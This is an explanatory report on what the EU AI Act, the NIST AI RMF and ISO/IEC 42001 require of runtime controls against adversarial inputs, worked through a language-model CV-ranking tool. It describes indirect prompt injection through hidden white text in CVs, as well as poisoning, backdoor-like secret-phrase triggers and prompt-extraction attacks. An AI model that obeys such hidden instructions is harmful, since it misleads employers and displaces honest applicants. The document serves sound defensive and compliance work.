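# Runtime controls against adversarial inputs: what the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 require

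## Adversarial inputs, runtime controls and three kinds of rule

An adversarial input is an input crafted to make an AI system behave contrary to its intended use. Runtime controls are measures that prevent, detect or contain such inputs while the system is in use, for instance a filter on incoming text or a shutdown procedure. Three documents bear on how organisations should handle adversarial inputs, and they differ in force. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a law backed by fines. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI, and those that meet it can obtain a certificate.

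### From altered images to hidden instructions

Much of the early research concerned image recognition. In one well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) labelled it a gibbon. The researchers had worked out which tiny change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error, and made all the changes at once. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model gives a significantly different and unwanted output. The AI Act also uses the term "model evasion".

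In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in an input to redirect a language model. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect when the instructions are in a document or web page that the system reads.

An employer might use a language model to rank job applicants. The software extracts the text of each CV, combines it with the job description and an instruction to score the candidate, and sends it all to the model. Suppose one applicant has added a line in white text on the white page, telling the model to rank them first. A recruiter who opens the CV will not notice the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text, and the model may act on it.

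*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses nearly the same case to explain why the problem is hard to fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one, so the employer's instruction and the applicant's text are both just earlier tokens.

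Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by training a model to give their instructions priority or by putting tags around untrusted text. In David C's view, though, both methods impose a distinction between instructions and untrusted text that the technology itself does not make, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. *ResumeShield* (2026) attributes the weakness in hiring systems to a single condition, which is that untrusted candidate text reaches the channel that carries instructions. A filter that looks for white lettering does not remove this condition, because the text can be delivered in other ways.

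Some applicants hide text in their CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text and flagged 2,030, about 1%. Applicants can match the text colour to the background, shrink the type to one point, place words outside the visible page or bury them in a layer of the PDF file. Manual checks suggested that about 86% of the flags were right, so the count includes some false alarms. The researchers still call the 1% figure a conservative lower bound, because their detectors may have missed hidden text among the many unflagged CVs. A manual check of 100 unflagged CVs found none, but a sample that small would often contain none even if one in a hundred unflagged CVs had hidden text.

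Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instruction. They contained hidden lists of skills or invented experience, which can influence keyword matching as well as a language model. Zhang and colleagues count these as prompt injection too, but under the narrower definition, which requires an instruction, they are a different kind of adversarial input. Based on the reported shares, only about 140 CVs in the whole collection contained an instruction such as "rank me first".

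Whether such text helps an applicant depends on the other applicants. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments with self-promotional passages that added no qualifications. The passages reliably raised an applicant's rank when the CVs were of similar quality and few applicants used them. When the candidates' quality varied, the effect was smaller on average, but a weaker candidate occasionally ranked above a stronger one.

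### Controls that act during operation

The main runtime controls are these.

| Control | What it does | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Screens or strips incoming content before the model receives it | Software compares the extracted text with the visible page and removes what a reader could not see |
| Output checking | Tests the model's answer before anyone relies on it | A separate check flags a score that the applicant's stated experience does not support |
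| Permission limits on tools | Restrict which files, functions and other programs the model can use | The model can return a score but cannot send email or open personnel files |
| Human confirmation | Holds an action until a person approves it | A recruiter approves the shortlist before rejections go out |
| Rate limiting | Caps the number of requests from one user, which slows attacks by trial and error | The portal accepts only a few versions of a CV from one applicant |
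| Logging and monitoring | Record inputs, outputs and tool use, and alert staff to unusual patterns | Staff can trace a strange ranking back to the CV behind it |
| Fallback or shutdown | Moves the work to a safer mode, or stops the system, after a fault or attack | Recruiters rank applicants by hand until the fault is fixed |

David C puts most weight on safeguards that do not rely on a language model, and distrusts filters that block known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also adopts a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a job applicant cannot send email in the employer's name, so the model should not be able to do so while processing the applicant's CV.

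That rule limits the damage an injected instruction can do elsewhere, but it does little to prevent the false ranking. The attacker in this case needs no tools, because the employer already asks the model for a score. Human confirmation is also weaker than it looks, because the recruiter who approves the shortlist sees the visible CV but not the hidden line. Rate limiting hardly matters if applicants submit once and never learn their score. The main defences are therefore checks on the output and the comparison between visible and extracted text. Zhang and colleagues report that hireEZ runs two detectors in production that look for text a human reader could not see.

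Developers also take measures before release. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial inputs, pair each with the correct answer and train the model on the pairs so that it makes fewer mistakes on similar inputs. This changes the model itself but cannot alert anyone to an attack in progress. Improving the defence means training again, whereas an operator can tighten a filter or withdraw a permission the same day. The distinction between pre-release measures and runtime controls is not exact, because engineers usually design a permission limit before release even though it takes effect in use.

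The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists measures from both groups together in recital 12, an explanatory paragraph ahead of the law's articles. The list includes "refusal training" and "runtime prompt guardrails". But the recital concerns a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, so it doesn't show what the Act requires of a hiring system.

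### Why hiring systems are high-risk

The AI Act applies its main safety requirements, including Article 9 on risk management and Article 15 on robustness and cybersecurity, only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring, border control and recruitment. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

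The reasoning appears in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and a decision at that stage can shape a person's career and livelihood. Employers also hold far more power and information than applicants. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranking such as a "top 5", which is essentially the same as the hiring system described above.

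The European Commission's guidelines classify the ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because it remains a primary input to their decision. Employers sometimes assume that a final human decision is enough to take the tool out of this category. A program that only converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories may fall outside it, since the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. The guidelines are still a consultation draft, but the final version is unlikely to classify the ranking tool differently because the wording of Annex III clearly covers it.

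The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Many such companies build on a third party's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company that builds the hiring system is still responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. That company may lack the technical information about the model that it needs to prove compliance.

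### How each instrument binds

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a guide by the vendor Glacis. For small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

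The NIST AI RMF, published in January 2023, is voluntary and carries no penalties. NIST does not inspect or certify the organisations that use it. The framework can still become binding between two companies if a customer writes it into a contract, as an employer buying the hiring system could do.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is also voluntary, but an organisation can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard and issue a certificate if it passes. The auditor examines the organisation's management system, meaning how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. A certificate for the software company therefore doesn't show how its hiring tool would perform in a test.

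Harmonised standards do have legal effect under the AI Act. These are European standards that put legal requirements into technical terms, and the standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains in its published answers on standardisation that the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. A provider may choose another route, but it must then justify its own measures.

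ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this protection. According to the European Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires of providers, so the Commission requested a separate European standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that this standard came out in October 2026. The others were still in development then, including the cybersecurity standard, draft prEN 18282. A published standard creates the presumption only after the Commission has assessed it against the Act and the Official Journal has cited it.

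### When the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cooley puts the postponements at 16 and 12 months.

The European Parliament and Council moved the dates because the harmonised standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They reasoned that keeping the original timetable would have raised compliance costs without good cause.

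If a provider has lawfully placed a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to that type only once its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling its CV-ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without meeting Articles 9 and 15. It would lose that exemption if it later replaced the tool's language model and this significantly changed the tool's design.

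## What Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act say

Articles 9 and 15 are among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 9 requires a procedure for finding and reducing a system's risks, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither mentions prompt injection or runtime controls by name, so providers have to derive their duties from more general wording. The European Parliament and Council did not change the wording of either article when they postponed the high-risk rules in 2026.

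### The general duty in Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page on its help site for the Act, reproduces all five paragraphs of the article. Under paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy (how often they are right), robustness (how well they cope with faults) and cybersecurity (how well they withstand attackers), and to perform "consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. If a hiring tool resists hidden instructions at launch but fails a year later because applicants have found new wording, its provider has a problem under paragraph 1 even though nobody has changed the software.

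The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level. Article 8 requires providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and recital 74 applies the same two criteria to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not define the state of the art. "Generally acknowledged" suggests established good practice, so a provider would probably not have to adopt a defence that first appeared in a research paper last month. Good practice also changes, so a detector that meets it when the hiring tool goes on sale may fall short two years later.

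Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity by name.

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A provider that knows hidden text can change a score must therefore tell the employer.

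### Faults in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

Paragraph 4 covers problems that arise without an attacker. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those that result from interaction with people or other systems. In the hiring tool, text extraction may jumble the lines of a two-column CV, or an applicant may use a downloaded template containing invisible filler text left by its designer. Either could lead to a wrong score.

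Providers must take technical and organisational measures against such faults, but Article 15(4) largely lets them choose which ones. They may use redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Recital 75 adds the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies occur or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. Such a mechanism is a runtime control, although the recital doesn't use that term and concerns faults and unexpected situations more than deliberate attacks.

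Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the hiring tool retrains on recruiters' shortlists, and recruiters mostly follow the tool's rankings. A manipulated ranking could then affect the scores of people who apply months later.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction in a CV fits most of this description, because it is an attempt to alter an output (the score) by exploiting a vulnerability (the model's inability to keep instructions apart from data). It is less clear whether an applicant whom the employer invited to upload a CV counts as an unauthorised third party.

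It is less clear whether hidden lists of invented skills, which Zhang and colleagues found far more often than instructions, exploit a vulnerability. A keyword matcher that counts those skills is working as its developers intended. The vulnerability, if there is one, is that the software reads text a recruiter cannot see.

The two paragraphs also set different standards. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which suggests the greatest achievable effort. Paragraph 5 has no such phrase, and its first sentence is absolute if read alone, but its second requires only that technical solutions be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Authorities will probably read the two sentences together, since no software withstands every attack. One of the main disputes about the article is how much freedom "appropriate" gives the provider.

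### The attacks and measures listed in paragraph 5

The last sentence of paragraph 5 concerns "AI specific vulnerabilities" and names several kinds of attack.

| Term in the Act | Meaning | Example in the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data set | Someone plants false records of past hires so that the tool learns to favour one university |
| Model poisoning | Manipulation of pre-trained components used in training | The provider builds on a downloaded model that already reacts to a secret phrase |
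| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake | A CV contains wording or hidden text that raises its score |
| Confidentiality attacks | Attempts to extract information that should stay secret | Text in a CV makes the model reveal its scoring instructions |
| Model flaws | Not explained in the Act; presumably weaknesses in the model itself | The model gives the same CV a different score when the order of applicants changes |

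The list does not mention prompt injection. The closest item is the third, inputs designed to make the model err, which is broad enough to include a hidden instruction. The first sentence of paragraph 5 also applies to every attempt to exploit a vulnerability, listed or not. A provider could argue that the terms in brackets after the third item come from research on classifiers, and that a language model which follows an instruction has not made a mistake in that sense. The provider would gain little from this argument, both because the first sentence applies anyway and because the employer wanted a ranking by merit and received something else.

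The provider's technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. The Act doesn't define the five verbs. Prevention can take place before release, for instance through adversarial training, or in operation, when software removes text that a recruiter could not see. Detecting a manipulated CV is only possible in operation, since the CV reaches the system when an applicant uploads it, but the provider can look for poisoned training data before release. To respond, the employer might set the suspect CV aside and rank the other applicants by hand. Resolving the attack could involve rescoring everyone who applied for the job and repairing the text extraction. By "control for", the drafters probably meant limiting the damage, as a permission limit does, rather than the statistical sense of allowing for the effect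 of some factor.

At least for adversarial inputs, then, detection and response make little sense unless some control is active while the system is in use. This is the strongest support for runtime controls in the wording of Article 15. The European Commission's summary of the article leaves out detection and response, mentioning only "measures to prevent cyber-attacks", and also omits the words "where appropriate". The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

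"Where appropriate" means that a provider does not need every measure against every attack. A company that does no training of its own, for example, has little use for a tool that screens training data. It is harder to tell from the text whether the phrase also allows a provider to omit detection and rely on prevention alone. But the phrase qualifies only the last sentence of the paragraph. If a well-known attack succeeds easily, the system is not resilient in the sense of the first sentence, even if the provider thought its measures were appropriate.

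Recital 76, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, from attacks on a system's other digital assets and underlying infrastructure. Unlike Article 15, it names membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The recital calls on providers to take suitable measures, "such as security controls", and to consider the underlying infrastructure, which for the hiring tool would include the upload portal and the database of CVs. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties and Article 15 to "unauthorised" ones, and the two words may not describe the same applicants.

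According to iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry for the draft European standard on cybersecurity, the standard's scope repeats this part of Article 15 almost word for word, including the five verbs and "where appropriate". But the standard addresses organisational as well as technical solutions, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. A company rule that recruiters must open every shortlisted CV is therefore not among the measures paragraph 5 lists.

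### The procedure in Article 9

Article 9 covers all risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that a high-risk system can pose, and attacks are only one source of them. The provider must set up a risk management system, document it and keep it up to date throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 2 divides the work into four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when the system is used for its intended purpose.
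2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that show up in data from post-market monitoring.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in the first step.

For the first step, a provider could follow a CV through the system. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages: parsing (software extracts information from the CV), representation learning (the text is turned into numbers), scoring, shortlisting, and the recruiter's final decision. Hidden text enters during parsing and can change the score.

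The second step requires an estimate, because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of CVs and a hidden instruction in about 0.07%, which allows a rough estimate of the probability. If those rates hold for a given job, a vacancy with 300 applicants would attract about three CVs with hidden text, and about one such vacancy in five would attract a CV with a hidden instruction. Severity depends on how far the instruction moves its author up the ranking and who drops off the shortlist. The probability is less stable than that of a mechanical fault, since more applicants will try the trick if word spreads that it works.

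The Act defines misuse as use that does not accord with the system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. An employer that used the hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss would be a clear case. A manipulated CV fits the definition less well, because the applicant is hardly a user of the tool and the employer is using it as intended, to rank CVs. The risk is therefore better seen as arising in intended use, which places it in the first step. Counts of hidden text in real CVs have been published, so a provider could not easily call the risk unforeseeable.

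Because of this classification, a literal reading requires the measures in the fourth step to address only the risks from the first step, which leaves out risks that arise solely from misuse. Paragraph 5 partly closes this gap by requiring providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under paragraph 2 as a whole.

Article 9(3) limits the procedure to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. This excludes the risk that a recruiter accepts a bribe to change a shortlist. It includes prompt injection because developers can make it less frequent and less harmful, even if David C is right that they may never fully prevent it. The limit could have the strange effect of excluding a risk from Article 9 because no design could reduce it at all. Article 15(5) does not contain this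 limit.

The measures can also interfere with each other, and Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the requirements interact. For example, scanned CVs often contain an invisible layer of machine-readable text, which scanning software adds to make them searchable. If the provider's filter deleted all invisible text, it would block many hidden instructions, but the model might also receive an honest applicant's scanned CV as a blank page. The filter would then improve cybersecurity but reduce accuracy. The provider can avoid this problem by comparing the invisible layer with the image of the page, though this takes more computing.

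### The order of measures and the remaining risk

Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train them.

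At the first level, the provider of the hiring tool could extract text from an image of the page, so that most text invisible to a recruiter never reaches the model. At the second, it could add a detector for the remaining suspicious passages and a check on unusual scores. At the third, it would explain to employers what the detector can miss. Runtime controls mostly belong to the second level, so a provider that relied on a filter alone would have to explain why a safer design was not feasible. Relying only on a warning to recruiters would be weaker still, because providers have to consider the technical knowledge and experience they can expect of a deployer, and few recruiters know how to look for hidden text in a PDF.

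Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard after these measures, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes this judgement. The provider has to make it first because it runs the procedure, and an authority can later disagree.

The Act does not define an acceptable level either. Suppose the detector catches nine in ten hidden instructions. On the estimate above, a CV with an undetected instruction would reach about one vacancy in fifty. A small employer might never encounter one, but a provider whose tool handles 10,000 such vacancies a year would let through about 200. Not all of these instructions would succeed, but each one that did could deprive another applicant of an interview. The provider has to judge this hazard separately and then together with others, such as bias against older applicants.

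Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which could matter for a tool that ranks applicants for apprenticeships. Article 9(10) allows companies that already run a risk management process under other EU laws to combine it with the one Article 9 requires.

### Testing against thresholds set beforehand

Article 9(6) requires testing to help the provider choose its risk management measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and complies with the requirements of Section 2. Those requirements include Article 15, so a provider can hardly show compliance by testing the hiring tool only on honest CVs.

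Under Article 9(8), providers must test the system before it goes on the market or into service, and at earlier stages of development as appropriate. They must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the share of manipulated CVs that reach the shortlist. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often the system may fail. Setting both beforehand prevents the provider from choosing a limit to fit the results.

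Suppose the provider decides that no more than 2% of hidden instructions may succeed and wants 95% confidence that its system meets this limit. If the true success rate were 2%, the chance that 149 independent attacks would all fail would be 0.98 to the power of 149, or just under 5%, so a run of 149 test attacks without a success would meet the threshold. A run of 50 would be far too weak as evidence, because the chance that all 50 would fail is about 36%.

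These figures are only an illustration, since the Act does not prescribe a metric or a threshold. They also hold only if real attacks resemble the test set, which is reasonable to assume for random faults but not for an attacker who studies the filter and rewrites the hidden line until it passes.

Paragraph 8 does not expressly require tests after release. Article 17, on the provider's quality management system, partly fills this gap by requiring the provider to have procedures for tests before, during and after development, and to specify how often it carries them out.

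### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Both articles depend on information about how the system behaves in use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify risks. Under Article 19, the provider must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a hiring tool has to decide whether to log the extracted text of each CV. Without that text, it would be hard to prove later that a hidden instruction caused a strange ranking.

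Through post-market monitoring under Article 72, providers collect and review experience from systems already in use, so that they notice when they need to act. They use the findings in the third step of Article 9. If the findings give a provider reason to think the system no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate.

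Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. One false ranking would probably not qualify by itself, but it might if the manipulation led to unlawful discrimination.

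### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider may be able to show compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. That law sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its Article 12(1), reproduced online in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, applies to products that are also high-risk AI systems.

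The law deems a product to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions are met. First, the product must fulfil the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I, such as protection against unauthorised access. Second, the manufacturer's processes for finding and repairing vulnerabilities must comply with Part II. Third, the EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally takes responsibility for compliance, must demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. Article 9 and the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15 still apply separately.

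Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added a matching provision, Article 42(3), to the AI Act. High-risk AI systems that fall within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if they meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 42(3) adds no conditions of its own.

It therefore changed very little. In recital 19, the European Parliament and Council explain that they repeated the existing rule to make it more visible and that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same. The paragraph began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026). But Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from 11 December 2027, according to the firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of that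 law. That is nine days after the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools.

Article 42(3) doesn't mention AI-specific attacks, but the third condition is a strong argument that ordinary software security isn't enough. The declaration has to demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15, which includes adversarial examples and poisoning. Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading. In the version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, systems count as compliant only "in so far as" the declaration demonstrates that they meet the requirements. According to the rest of the recital, in a copy by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts to alter an AI system's behaviour, including "data poisoning or adversarial attacks", and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

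To use this route, the provider must therefore deal with AI-specific attacks. It is less certain what evidence will be enough. Recital 77 is not binding by itself, the essential requirements are written for software in general, and declarations of conformity are usually short. One of the essential requirements is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of a risk assessment. This is awkward for any product built on a language model if prompt injection counts as such a vulnerability.

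The hiring tool may not be able to use this route, because many employers use such software through a web browser and the Cyber Resilience Act generally covers remote processing only as part of a product. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026) lists remote data processing among the questions about scope that the European Commission's new guidance addresses. A tool outside the Cyber Resilience Act still has to meet Article 15 directly.

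For products that fall under both laws, the AI Act's conformity assessment normally covers the cybersecurity requirements too, with special treatment for critical products, according to DATUREX's *Recital 78*. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

Article 42(2) also provides an older route. If a provider obtains a certificate for its system under an EU cybersecurity scheme referenced in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system complies with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers them. A certificate that does not cover adversarial inputs would therefore give no presumption of compliance for them.

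### The Commission's guidelines on the requirements

Providers still have little official guidance on how to apply these articles. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk. Paragraph 4 of the general principles announces further guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, but gives no date. No draft of these appears to have come out by early December 2026. The classification draft had missed an initial deadline in February 2026 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

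The European Parliament and Council set dates for two narrower documents. By 1 August 2027 the Commission should publish guidelines for AI in products covered by Annex I, including advice on combining Article 9 with existing risk management. Those guidelines will not be written for hiring tools, which come under Annex III. By 2 September 2027 the Commission must publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. Providers of hiring tools will then have three months to use it before the high-risk rules apply. For the other requirements, recital 40 specifies only that supporting measures should be ready "in due time".

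Some researchers and companies have started to write their own guidance. Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of requirements and questions for recruitment systems built on another company's model. The checklist may help a provider collect and organise its evidence, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

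## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says

The AI RMF addresses many of the same topics as Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, but it is voluntary. It lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve and does not prescribe how to achieve them. One outcome, MEASURE 2.7, directly concerns security, and several others concern systems already in use.

### Functions, categories and subcategories

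NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies, roles and attitudes to risk, and applies across the other three. The organisation works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong in MAP, tests and tracks those risks in MEASURE, and decides what to do about them in MANAGE. The functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories. MEASURE 2.7, for example, is the seventh subcategory in the second category of MEASURE.

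Each subcategory states an outcome, such as staff monitoring the system in production, rather than a control, such as a filter that removes invisible text from each CV. Two companies could reach the same outcome with quite different software. NIST also notes that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may choose to apply only some of the categories. An employer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that its hiring tool "follows the AI RMF" unless the vendor names the subcategories it applied and explains what it did for each.

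The subcategories rarely specify who should act. The software company and the employer can both use the framework, so they would have to agree on which of them monitors the rankings.

### Security and resilience in MEASURE 2.7

Under MEASURE 2.7, "AI system security and resilience" are "evaluated and documented". NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the full framework document, describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Security includes resilience but also covers ways to "avoid, protect against, respond to, or recover from attacks". The document lists adversarial examples among common security concerns. This passage does not mention prompt injection, which was still a new term in January 2023, but it extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model or its data, which is broad enough to include a hidden instruction in a CV.

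These verbs resemble the five in Article 15(5), but they are part of a term's definition, and the outcome itself covers only evaluation and documentation. If the software company runs 149 test attacks on its hiring tool and accurately records that 60 succeeded, it has achieved MEASURE 2.7 as worded, although the tool is plainly insecure.

Under the MANAGE function, the company then decides whether deployment should go ahead (MANAGE 1.1) and plans a response to each high-priority risk (MANAGE 1.3). NIST lists four possible responses: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. A company could therefore document that hidden instructions often work, accept the risk and still follow the framework, if this fits the risk tolerance it has set for itself. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider also makes the first judgement about residual risk, but an authority can overrule it.

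MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience "as identified in the map function", so a company that never listed hidden text as a threat could leave it out of its security evaluation. MAP 5.1 makes this less likely because it calls for estimates of likelihood and magnitude based on sources such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. The counts of hidden text by Zhang and colleagues are evidence of this kind, so a company that ignored them would have applied MAP 5.1 poorly.

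NIST's companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for this subcategory that go beyond evaluation alone. According to myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, a third-party copy, the suggestions include security metrics, red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and countermeasures such as authentication and throttling. Throttling, or rate limiting, does little in the hiring system.

### Subcategories on monitoring, shutdown and incidents

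Six other subcategories bear on adversarial inputs. The middle column below shortens their wording.

| Subcategory | Outcome | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.4 | Staff monitor the "functionality and behavior" of the system and its components in production | The company tracks how often a score is far higher than the visible CV supports |
| MEASURE 2.6 | The system is safe, its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and it "can fail safely" | When text extraction fails, the tool passes the CV to a recruiter instead of scoring it zero |
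| MANAGE 2.3 | Staff follow procedures to "respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk" | Applicants begin hiding instructions in their photographs, and the company has a procedure for attacks it did not foresee |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and clear responsibilities exist to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not fit its intended use | A named manager can turn off the ranking and have recruiters read the CVs |
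| MANAGE 4.1 | The organisation carries out its monitoring plans after deployment, including user feedback, appeal and override, incident response and recovery | A rejected applicant can ask a person to look at the decision |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Staff track incidents and errors, recover from them and tell those concerned, "including affected communities" | The company tells employers which rankings were false, and they tell the applicants |

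MEASURE 2.4 is the framework's clearest support for a control that acts during operation. The word "components" matters for the hiring tool because hidden text enters during text extraction. A company that monitored only the final scores could miss a manipulated CV whose author was a plausible candidate anyway. Monitoring the extraction step would show that the software had read 200 words no recruiter could see. But monitoring alone does not block anything, and MEASURE 2.4 does not specify how quickly anyone should react.

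MANAGE 2.4 comes closest to naming a particular runtime control, since it calls for a way to switch the system off. That only helps if somebody notices the problem, and most recruiters would not recognise a malfunction if a hidden instruction moved one applicant from twelfth place to second.

MEASURE 2.6 has the most detailed wording, with metrics for robustness, real-time monitoring and response times to failures. It fits the hiring system less well because NIST defines safety in terms of danger to human life, health, property or the environment, and a false ranking doesn't directly threaten any of these. For a medical device or a delivery robot, MEASURE 2.6 would matter as much as MEASURE 2.7.

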